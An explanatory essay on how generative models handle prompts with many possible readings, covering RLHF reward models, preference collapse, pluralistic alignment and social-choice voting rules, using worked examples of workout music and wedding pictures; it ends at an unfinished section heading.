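# Whose preferences a generative model should serve when one prompt has many intended meanings, and how to learn them

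## Why one prompt can call for many different outputs

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples how to produce new text, images or music. The user steers it with a prompt, usually a line or two of ordinary language, and most prompts fit many different outputs. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "upbeat workout music", which can mean a retro guitar solo or a techno-pop beat. Each of these is a reading of the prompt, a way of understanding it and filling in what it leaves unstated. The reading a system uses when it gets no further guidance is its default. Someone has to choose that default, knowingly or not, and a user who wanted a different reading has to accept the result or correct it.

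Longer prompts help only up to a point. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) observe that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture in an image might have to grow to the scale of the pixels themselves. People therefore write down what seems essential and leave the rest implicit, which causes problems when they omit something that matters. For example, a user might request a picture of a family having breakfast without describing the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is meant to advertise furniture, the table probably matters more than the food, but the prompt doesn't indicate that purpose.

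### Ambiguity, underspecification and taste

People who type the same words can want different pictures for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), a position paper about systems that turn scene descriptions into images, offers the most useful framework for sorting these reasons. It starts from the idea that sentences and pictures both give incomplete information about a scene but leave out different things. For example, a sentence can omit where the light comes from, but a photographic image has to be lit from somewhere, so the system must supply a detail that the user never mentioned.

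A prompt is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", the cat may be on the skateboard, or the mouse, or both. A single word can also be ambiguous, as in "the man picked up the bat", where the bat is either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. So can a number, since "three people holding a large book" may involve one book or three. Such readings are usually few enough to list, but *CCG Diffusion* (2026), a paper on grammatical ambiguity in image generation, notes that models that take both pictures and text do not yet reliably use a picture to work out which meaning of a sentence applies.

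The prompt "a monkey cutting a cake" has a clear meaning but leaves details of the picture undecided, such as what the monkey cuts with. This is underspecification, and the list of undecided details has no natural end. For "a man counting money in a car", the design of the banknotes and the side the steering wheel is on depend on the country, which the prompt doesn't name. A prompt can also leave open the style and viewpoint, such as whether the image is a photograph or a woodcut, whether the scene is viewed from above or from a child's height, and whether the subject faces the viewer. Hutchinson and colleagues also use the word "underspecification" for double meanings. It helps to keep the two apart because a system can offer a user both meanings of "bat", but it cannot offer every possible picture of a monkey cutting a cake.

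People who agree on both the meaning and the details of a prompt can still differ in taste. Another prompt in the same paper is "The New York City skyline in ukiyo-e style by van Gogh" (ukiyo-e is a Japanese tradition of woodblock prints). Two users may agree that both images in a pair follow this prompt but disagree about which is better. A rough test for whether a disagreement is about taste is whether adding a phrase to the prompt would end it. Writing "wooden baseball bat" makes clear which kind of bat the user means, but both users may be unsure what to add to the skyline prompt. The test is rough because taste and meaning overlap in practice. For example, someone who dislikes techno-pop is also likely to mean something else by "workout music".

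### What caption-and-output pairs teach

Developers first train most image and music generators on existing pictures or recordings, each paired with a text called a caption. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each picture or recording given its caption.

A small invented case shows where this leads. Suppose the data hold 100 clips with the caption "upbeat workout music", 70 of them techno-pop and 30 guitar. Write *q* for the probability that the model gives to techno-pop. The quantity that training minimises, the average loss, is then

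$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

and it is smallest at *q* = 0.7. In general, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives for language models, minimising this kind of loss brings the model's distribution of outputs as close as possible to the distribution in the data. A perfectly trained model would therefore play techno-pop seven times in ten. Ten million more clips of the same kind would make the 70% more exact, and they would contain no more information about what the person now typing wants to hear.

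The same arithmetic shows what goes wrong when a training record marks one output as the right one. If the record is a guitar clip, its loss is −log(1 − *q*), which the model can reduce only by making techno-pop less likely, even though a techno-pop clip would have suited the caption equally well. The record doesn't show which other outputs would be acceptable. Over many records, the updates balance out at the proportions in the data. But when an unusual caption has only one recording, only what the model has learned from similar captions counteracts the update. Evaluation has the same problem when it compares an output with one stored answer, because a good techno-pop clip counts as a miss if the stored clip is a guitar solo.

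How the proportions came about therefore matters. When a prompt leaves something open, Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" may well produce an image of a man. People also wrote the training captions for purposes other than requesting an image. One caption for a portrait might read "Michelle LaVaughn Robinson Obama, born 1964, Chicago, Illinois", which explains the picture without describing anything visible in it, while another caption for the same portrait might describe a seated woman looking at the viewer. Captions also tend to omit what everybody takes for granted. Portraits commonly show the face, but few captions mention it, so a model can learn to show faces without learning the words that would let a user change that.

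Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways for a system to respond to an open prompt. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", is to make the picture as vague as the text, for example by blurring the background, turning the figure away, or drawing the boss as a stick figure. This has limits, since it is hard to draw a cross between the animal and the sports equipment that people would accept as "the bat". The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of images that covers the possible readings. They consider this more practical, but admit that someone must still decide which possibilities belong in the set. It also lets the user pick one of several outputs, and the system can record that pick.

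### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such picks to adjust a model so that people prefer its outputs. It suits cases where nobody can write down what a good output is. Lambert contrasts a question with a definite answer, such as who is president of the United States, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two quite different poems can both fulfil the request, and most people find it much easier to say which they like than to write a better one.

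RLHF proceeds in stages:

1. Developers start from a model that can already respond to prompts, and have it produce two or more outputs for each one.
2. People choose the output they prefer. The choice is relative: both outputs may be good, or both bad.
3. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score.
4. The generator produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

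The third stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the probability that a judge prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose the techno-pop clip has a score of 1.405 and the guitar clip a score of 1.000. The gap is 0.405, and *e*<sup>−0.405</sup> is about 0.667, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.667), or about 0.60. It predicts that the techno-pop clip will win 60% of comparisons. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

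Training runs this calculation in reverse, adjusting the gap until the predicted rate matches the observed one. The gap widens a little each time a judge picks techno-pop and narrows a little each time a judge picks guitar. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same procedure for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When there are many outputs and every pair is compared equally often, the resulting ranking matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule.

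But a 60% rate can arise in different ways. Every listener might waver and pick techno-pop six times in ten. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a mild version of this, in which a person has no strong view about which of two synonyms a sentence should use. Or sixty listeners in a hundred might always mean techno-pop by "workout music" while the other forty always mean guitar. Both groups of judges produce the same score gap of 0.405, because the standard reward model receives the prompt and the output but nothing about the person who chose. Any default will do in the first case, but in the second a fixed default fails a large group every time.

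### The penalty for moving away from the original model

The last stage carries a risk of its own. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a generator trained hard against it can keep raising the score after people have stopped liking the results better. This is over-optimisation; Lambert's examples from language models include repeated text and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF, the reference model. The generator is trained to maximise

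$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{reference model})$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the new model often produces things that the reference model would hardly ever have produced.

This objective has an exact best solution, which makes the new probability of each output proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>r/β</sup>, where *r* is the output's score. The following results are for the workout clips, with each style treated as a single output, the 70:30 split from the caption data, and the score gap of 0.405 from the comparisons.

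| Weight of the penalty (β) | Techno-pop to guitar | Share of techno-pop |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 135 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0 (no penalty) | no guitar | 100% |

So a preference that four judges in ten did not share can remove the guitar almost entirely. The low values of β are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning* describes RLHF as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, which corresponds to β of 0.1 or 0.01. With no penalty, and many clips instead of two, the solution is a single top-scoring clip for each prompt, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". These results describe the mathematical optimum, which real training runs only approach, but the tendency also appears in practice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from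 Human Feedback* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made a language model's outputs less varied.

People sometimes want less variety, for instance when reducing it removes bad recordings. But reducing variety is a poor outcome when the outputs differed because they reflected different interpretations of the prompt. Some preferences concern the whole set of outputs, such as wanting a balance of men and women among pictures of bosses, and no single image can satisfy those.

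Adjusting β does not solve the problem. A heavy penalty preserves the proportions of the caption data, along with whatever habits produced them, while a light one amplifies the majority preference among the judges. A setting in between may be a sensible default for a user about whom nothing is known, but no setting takes into account that the user who typed "upbeat workout music" had a guitar in mind.

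### Three ways to settle a reading

Developers can accept this and pool everyone's feedback without regard to who gave it, as in RLHF as described above. This is appealing because it requires nothing from the user, and a common score seems reasonable for qualities that nearly all listeners value, such as a clean recording. When some listeners want guitar and others want techno-pop, pooling their feedback amounts to taking a vote.

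A system can instead learn each individual's preferences. A personalised reward model takes the prompt, the output and information about the user, such as a record of earlier choices, so the same clip can score high for one person and low for another. New users have no such history. The approach also relies on people meaning the same thing each time, but someone who exercises to techno-pop all week may want guitar music on Saturday.

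The last option is to ask the user. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) use the term "specification alignment" in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* for letting users state what they want, check how the system has understood it, and correct mistakes. In their example, a user types "Write a TODO app", and the system replies that it will write a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that lets the user add and delete items. The user can then object before the system does any work. Each question takes time and patience, though, so it is important to choose the few that matter.

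Asking the user also works only if they have an answer and can put it into words. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats the difficulty of describing a mental picture as the central problem of image generation, and has users compare images instead. Sometimes the user has no settled picture to describe. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a hypothetical manager who asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account, rejects the resulting risk analysis, and cannot say what they wanted instead. It takes two more exchanges for this to become a request for a short summary for a meeting. A user in the manager's position could not answer "guitar or techno-pop?" either, at least until they had heard some of each.

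## Arguments over whose preferences should count

A system has to produce something even when a user cannot yet say what they want, so somebody else's preferences often decide what it produces. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the prompt "a wedding" implies many objects, but at a minimum only two people. It doesn't specify who those people are, what they wear or where they stand, so the picture might show a white dress in a church, a red sari under a canopy, or two men in suits at a registry office.

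Five parties could claim a say in which of these appears: the person who typed the prompt, the average user, the paid raters who stand in for users, the people depicted, and the developer who sets defaults and limits. People arguing over these claims often merge two questions. The first is what this user meant. If the user had something in mind, that question has an answer, and evidence can bring a system closer to it. For example, a system that shows a church to a woman planning a Hindu wedding has misread her prompt. The second is whose wishes should prevail when they conflict. If a user wants a wedding picture that mocks the couple's religion, the system may have interpreted the request correctly, but whether it should comply is a question of values that more data about the user will not settle.

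### The user, the average user and the raters

The user has the most obvious claim. Only she knows whether the picture is for an invitation, a shop window or a school project, and the result affects her most directly. But she may not know what she left out. Someone who has only been to church weddings may ask for "a wedding" without thinking to type "church", and may not notice that the system made a choice. Her satisfaction with the picture doesn't prove much, because people's preferences adapt to what is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on this point. A user who only ever sees church weddings may come to prefer them.

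The case for serving the average user is strongest when the system knows nothing about the person typing. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for a picture of a wedding, 70 mean a church wedding, 20 a bride in a sari and 10 a registry office. Drawing a church wedding disappoints the fewest people, but it disappoints the same 30 every time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that methods which fit the average preference treat human variation as noise when it is information. The average helps the system guess what a stranger meant, but it doesn't give the 70 the right to decide how the other 30 see their weddings drawn.

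In practice, developers rarely measure what the average user prefers. They pay raters instead, which has advantages because raters look at actual outputs, can learn a task, and are available before the product has users. A rater is probably as good a judge as anyone of faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a bride with six fingers. But a rater who chooses between a church wedding and a bride in a sari is either guessing what an absent user wants or expressing their own taste.

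The raters are also few. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker" in the training of language models, with typically fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. Five contractors supplied half of the data in one OpenAI dataset, and about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% in one from Anthropic. Kirk and colleagues call the result implicit personalisation, because the model adapts to the particular people who rate it. These figures come from early text datasets, and later projects may have recruited more widely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the judgements also go out of date, because the training signal is fixed when developers collect it and a deployed model keeps optimising for it while its users change.

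### What the word "alignment" leaves out

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) think most people agree too easily that a model should be aligned with human preferences. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It means a word that very different groups can support because it has no fixed meaning, which lets whoever has the power decide what it means. They argue that "alignment" works like this until someone has to collect data. That person must then decide which qualities matter and who defines them, so choosing which preferences to measure also means choosing whose preferences to measure.

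They break this down into two choices. The first is between broad and specific qualities. A developer can ask raters which wedding picture is better, or ask about specific traits such as realism or respectfulness. The second is between descriptive and prescriptive definitions of those qualities. Under a descriptive approach, raters decide for themselves what "respectful" means, and the data should capture their disagreements. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed guidelines and treats disagreement as error. Google's dialogue model LaMDA is an example of the prescriptive approach, since its raters judged safety by objectives that Google derived from its AI principles.

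Both approaches can go wrong on "a wedding". If raters simply choose the better picture, the data record their own ideas of a wedding, and if the guidelines tell them to prefer traditional dress, the data record what the guidelines' author considers traditional. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers state which approach they are using. They cite a paper that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, refers to disagreement as "noise". This is a persuasive argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show whose preferences should prevail, and a developer could follow the recommendation while consulting only 20 people.

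### The people depicted and the developer

Everyone considered so far judges how well the picture serves the user. The people depicted have a different kind of claim, because a picture can misrepresent them even when the user is delighted with it. Hutchinson and colleagues show generated images for "Wedding attire displayed on a mannequin" as an example of output that may carry gender and Western cultural biases. A user who wanted a white dress would have no complaint, but the harm comes from repetition. If a model produces a white wedding in a church nearly every time a prompt doesn't specify the kind of wedding, other people's weddings start to look like exceptions.

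Inspecting an image alone may not reveal what is wrong with it. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that a portrait of a Black woman is inoffensive, and so are the words "an angry person", but a system that produces that portrait in response to those words may reproduce a stereotype. They also mention that some Indigenous Australian societies have taboos on images of people who have recently died. A user from elsewhere who requests a wedding scene with a late relative of the couple might see nothing wrong with the image.

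Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for putting more weight on the people a harm would affect most: it is fairer, and these people tend to know more about the harm, which makes their judgements better evidence. If most raters fail to notice that an image is sexually demeaning, adding more raters like them will only make the mistake look more certain. But it is hard to decide who speaks for the people in an invented picture. They don't exist, so they can't be consulted, and real Hindu brides, for instance, will disagree about how an image generator should show a Hindu bride.

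The best argument for letting the developer decide is that somebody has to set a default, and only the developer sees the pattern across millions of pictures. A single user who asks for a wedding cannot tell that the system draws a church nine times in ten. Courts and regulators can also hold a developer accountable, which they cannot do with an average of users' preferences. However, developers have commercial interests and blind spots, and their deliberate corrections can go wrong, as with the images of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Still, a developer sets a default even without meaning to. If it trains on captioned photographs, mostly of church weddings, and never checks what "a wedding" produces, it has made church weddings the default.

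### Three forms of pluralism

If no single party's preferences should always take priority, a system could try to accommodate several parties. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. They wrote the definitions for language models but expect them to extend to images and audio.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a prompt. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes a prompt and an attribute, such as a culture or a set of values, and gives a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would give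 it.

The table applies these definitions to the invented 70, 20 and 10 users, and assumes that the reference population is the users themselves.

| Form | Output for "a wedding" | Users who get what they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three pictures side by side | All of them, once they have picked one |
| Steerable | The picture that fits the stated attribute | Depends on whether the attribute is given and correct |
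| Distributional | One picture: church 70% of the time, sari 20%, registry office 10% | 54% |
| For comparison: the majority's picture every time | Church | 70% |

The 54% is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², the chance that the picture drawn matches the picture meant. Distributional pluralism therefore serves fewer users than always drawing the church. In return, nobody loses every time, and the pictures as a whole resemble the weddings people have in mind. That matters more to the people depicted than to the user waiting for an invitation. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form mainly for simulating or studying a population. They also present evidence that standard alignment training works against it. They compared the survey answers of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, with those of people in the United States. The distance between the two distributions rose from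 0.37 before such training to 0.53 after it, where zero would mean they were identical.

Each form also requires someone to make a decision. Showing every reasonable wedding requires deciding what is reasonable, and a careless choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a common one. Matching a population requires choosing which population, and a generator that matches India will draw different weddings from one that matches Sweden. Steering can stereotype the people it is meant to serve if "Indian wedding" always produces the same red sari.

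Work on language models has since taken up all three forms. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives in one response. An earlier system needed several models, plus another to merge their answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a kind of steering in which the target is one user's values. Only steering uses information about the person typing. Overton pluralism leaves the choice to that person, which works well when there are three pictures to choose from but badly when there are three hundred.

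### Personalisation within limits

Steering the model to each user seems the natural way to honour the user's claim, and Kirk and colleagues set out the case for it in *Personalisation within bounds*. Users would need fewer attempts to get what they want. The system would adapt to groups the raters don't represent, and no company or group of contractors would have to decide what a good output is for everyone.

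They also list the risks. Giving feedback is unpaid work. A system that learns a user's tastes can reinforce that user's prejudices, and across a society this may deepen divisions. Personalisation also requires personal data, and a system may fill gaps in that data by profiling. This is a serious concern for a prompt like "a wedding", because the useful facts are the user's religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. A system that infers these from a surname may draw the right picture for many users but insult those it misjudges.

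Their proposal is to let users personalise within limits set at three levels:

1. Restrictions that follow from national or international law, such as bans on terrorist content. The company that provides the model must apply them, and nobody further down can remove them.
2. Restrictions and requirements that the model's provider, or the company that builds an application on it, adopts by choice. An invitation service might refuse to depict real people without their consent, or require varied couples when the prompt names none.
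3. The user's own requirements, which apply to everything the first two levels leave open. Here that would include the dress, the venue and the style.

A higher level always overrides a lower one. In Kirk and colleagues' example, a user's wish for a rude or sarcastic model may be acceptable, but a wish for a racist one is not. The framework is useful because it separates the two questions from the start of this section. The third level covers what the user meant, and the first two cover conflicts between the user and everyone else.

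It specifies who sets each limit but gives much less guidance on where the limit should be. Kirk and colleagues accept that this is a normative decision and that the first level will vary between jurisdictions. In a country that outlawed images of same-sex weddings, the picture of the two men would fall under the restrictions that no user may change. Provider-level limits also have a wide reach, since one company's decision about a popular model binds every application built on it.

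### Putting the default to a vote

A model needs shared limits and defaults, partly because a new user has no history to personalise from. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose setting them with social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual judgements into collective decisions. They start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, which would include the people depicted. If asking everyone is impractical, developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Others would speak for those who cannot easily be asked, such as small children.

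The next step is to make the voting rule explicit. Ordinary RLHF already combines many people's judgements, but only as a by-product of fitting one reward model. Conitzer and colleagues suggest designs that use an explicit rule. In one, a jury ranks the outputs for each prompt, and developers merge the rankings by a rule chosen in advance and train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an output, and developers combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of stakeholders.

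The choice of rule matters a great deal, as Conitzer and colleagues illustrate with an example of 23 voters and three options. Here the options are the three wedding pictures.

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Church | Sari | Registry office |
| 4 | Church | Registry office | Sari |
| 9 | Sari | Registry office | Church |
| 4 | Registry office | Church | Sari |
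| 2 | Registry office | Sari | Church |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The registry office wins with 25 points, against 24 for the sari and 20 for the church. Instant runoff removes the picture with the fewest first places, which is the registry office, and passes those six votes to the jurors' next choices. The church then beats the sari by 12 to 11. A third rule, Ranked Pairs, compares the pictures two at a time. The church beats the sari by 12 to 11, the sari beats the registry office by 13 to 10, and the registry office beats the church by 15 to 8, so every picture loses to one of the others. The rule discards the narrowest victory, the church's over the sari, and the sari wins.

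This circle illustrates the usual worry about the proposal, that diverse feedback will produce incoherent behaviour. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theorists discovered such problems and also developed the tools for handling them. All three rules turn the circle into a definite ranking, but they produce three different winners from the same ballots. Counting the jurors' preferences cannot show which rule is fair, so somebody has to defend the rule on other grounds. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accepts this and describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

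Some rules are nevertheless worse than others for this purpose. Generators often produce near-copies, and these can change the winner under the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF follow implicitly. Suppose 60 jurors prefer the church to the sari and 40 prefer the sari, so the church wins. Now add a second sari picture that everyone ranks just below the first. With two points for first place and one for second, the church gets 120 points and the first sari picture wins with 140, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Jurors can also exaggerate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an output deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first person pulls the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so the first person would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

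A voting rule can also give extra weight to whoever fares worst. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If *n* jurors give an output the scores *j*<sub>1</sub> to *j*<sub>n</sub>, its overall value is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,p} + j_2^{\,p} + \dots + j_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \quad \text{with } p = 1-\alpha,$$

for any α of zero or more except 1, where the geometric mean takes its place. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. Imagine a comic wedding picture that two users score 9 and a member of the group depicted scores 1, and a plainer picture with scores of 6, 6 and 5. The ordinary average favours the comic picture, by 6.3 to 5.7. At the other extreme the plainer one wins by 5 to 1. The claim of the people depicted has become a number that a developer can publish and others can dispute,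 provided that one person's 5 means roughly the same as another's.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider letting people who want different systems each have their own instead of voting, just as a group that cannot agree on a restaurant can split up. They worry that this might divide people unnecessarily or that the separate AI systems might come into conflict, but neither risk seems great when two couples want different pictures on their invitations.

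### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these proposals have the wrong goal if they aim to satisfy preferences. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn. Preferences can also be unacceptable, however many people hold them. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That doesn't mean the model should generate them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

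They also doubt that RLHF measures users' preferences. A rater who compares two responses is usually judging how well each meets a standard such as helpfulness. They call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. For example, a rater who picks the sari as the better wedding picture is not asking for a picture of a sari. In their view, systems should follow standards that suit their role, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, respects that person's values, and avoids harming others. A human illustrator who followed that ideal and was asked to draw "a wedding" would probably ask whose wedding it was.

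One reply is that the objection is weaker for pictures than for life in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that preferences remain useful as data about people's values, and that learning a reward is reasonable in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Choosing an image for an invitation looks like such a task. The objection has more force when a picture affects people other than the user, because the user's preference is then not enough to decide which picture to produce, however accurately the system has learned it.

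Another reply is that people may fail to agree on standards just as they fail to agree on pictures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers. First, systems could follow norms that people would agree to under fair conditions, even if they never actually negotiate. Second, where a system's use has little effect on others, each party can have its own system. Third, agreeing on a few principles should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. The second answer suits private invitations well, but it doesn't help with a default that millions of people see. The third is plausible, though they offer no test of it, and broad principles can hide disagreement as the word "alignment" does. Many people would support "Represent weddings respectfully" and still disagree about the comic picture.

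The proposal from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues overlaps with social choice. Conitzer and colleagues allow people to vote on principles as well as on outputs, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want affected people to help set the standards. They differ mainly over what to ask those people, and over whether the result is a preference to satisfy or a norm to follow. Either way, the system still has to find out what the individual user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a separate task from learning how to assist, since an assistant cannot infer from a standard such as respecting the user's wishes whether she meant the church or the sari.

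## What mathematics says about pooling people who mean different things

An ordinary reward model can't learn whether a user meant a church wedding or one with saris, because its training data don't record which wedding each rater had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, which covers anything that influenced a judgement but isn't among the reward model's inputs.

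In their opening example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most students a moment's reading, but leaves others without information they need to afford college. The reward model cannot score answers differently for these students because its input doesn't include anyone's income.

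Hidden context takes many forms. Raters differ in taste, and the same rater may choose differently on different days. A developer may merge answers to separate questions, such as which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Raters may also interpret a short prompt differently.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a Bradley–Terry reward model does with such data. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of judgements that favour output *a* over output *b*, across all hidden contexts. With *m* outputs, the Borda score of *a* is its average share:

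$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The theorem is that the reward model scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda score, where an output's comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited judgements, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

The proof looks at the point where training stops. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit, and at that point every output *a* satisfies

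$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the sum of *a*'s actual win rates, which equals *m* times its Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of *r<sub>a</sub>* for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher learned score.

Real reward models only approximate this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, which obscures the underlying voting rule. But they approach the result the theorem describes as the data grow, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove the problems that follow from the theorem.

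### Three clips for one prompt

Suppose a system can respond to "upbeat workout music" with a techno-pop clip, a guitar clip, or a mixed clip that puts a guitar riff over a techno-pop beat. Sixty percent of listeners mean techno-pop and forty percent mean guitar. Both groups like the mixed clip almost as much as their favourite, and each listener always picks the clip they value more.

| Clip | Value if the listener means techno-pop (60%) | Value if the listener means guitar (40%) | Average value | Borda score |
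|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-pop | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Guitar | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.433 |

Techno-pop beats each of the other clips in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.567. The mixed clip wins 40% of its comparisons with techno-pop and 60% of those with guitar, so its score is 0.5. Solving the equations above gives learned scores of about 0.27 for techno-pop, 0 for the mixed clip and −0.27 for guitar. RLHF would therefore favour techno-pop, which has no value to 40% of listeners, over a clip that would please nearly everyone.

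Siththaranjan and colleagues also show why this happens. An output's Borda score is its average percentile across each person's own ranking. The mixed clip is in the middle of both groups' rankings, so its value of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.5, as would a value of 0.1. Ignoring strength of feeling helps stop a few people with extreme views from dominating the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

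A different voting rule might not help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits known failures of the Borda count. One is that an output can lose even though a majority prefers it to each rival, as the church did once there was a second sari picture. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training losses that imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which use majority votes between pairs and so avoid that failure. But techno-pop wins both of its contests by 60 to 40, so those rules would also choose it over the mixed clip.

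Pooling works well when hidden context doesn't change which output is better. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if one output beats another in every hidden context, the pooled scores rank the two correctly. For example, a clean recording would score above a crackling copy of the same clip, whatever kind of music each listener meant.

### How training enlarges a majority

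The earlier calculation for the techno-pop and guitar clips started from caption data that already favoured techno-pop by 70 to 30. A modest majority can become a near-monopoly even without that head start. Suppose the original model produces each clip half the time. With a 60/40 split among listeners and a penalty of weight β, the best solution gives techno-pop odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

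At β = 1 the split stays at 60/40. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, and the system plays techno-pop 98% of the time. Even a 51% majority becomes 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Preference collapse can come from the original model as well as from a weak penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that at β = 1, even a perfect reward model gives biased results unless the original model was evenly split. For example, if the original model produced guitar music 99% of the time, a 60/40 preference for techno-pop would raise techno-pop's share only from 1% to about 1.5%. So collapse can also suppress what the majority wants. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses from the language model Llama-2-7B, they found similar imbalances: the original model often gave one response nearly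 all the probability. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer responses tend to have much lower probabilities.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, and the best solution then matches the reward model's proportions exactly. Used alone, the bonus made a small language model produce unnatural text, so they apply it only to responses the original model was reasonably likely to give and keep the usual penalty for the rest. This addresses the loss of variety that other researchers have measured in trained models. But as with the wedding pictures, matching the proportions gives fewer people what they meant than always serving the majority.

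### What comparisons reveal about average value

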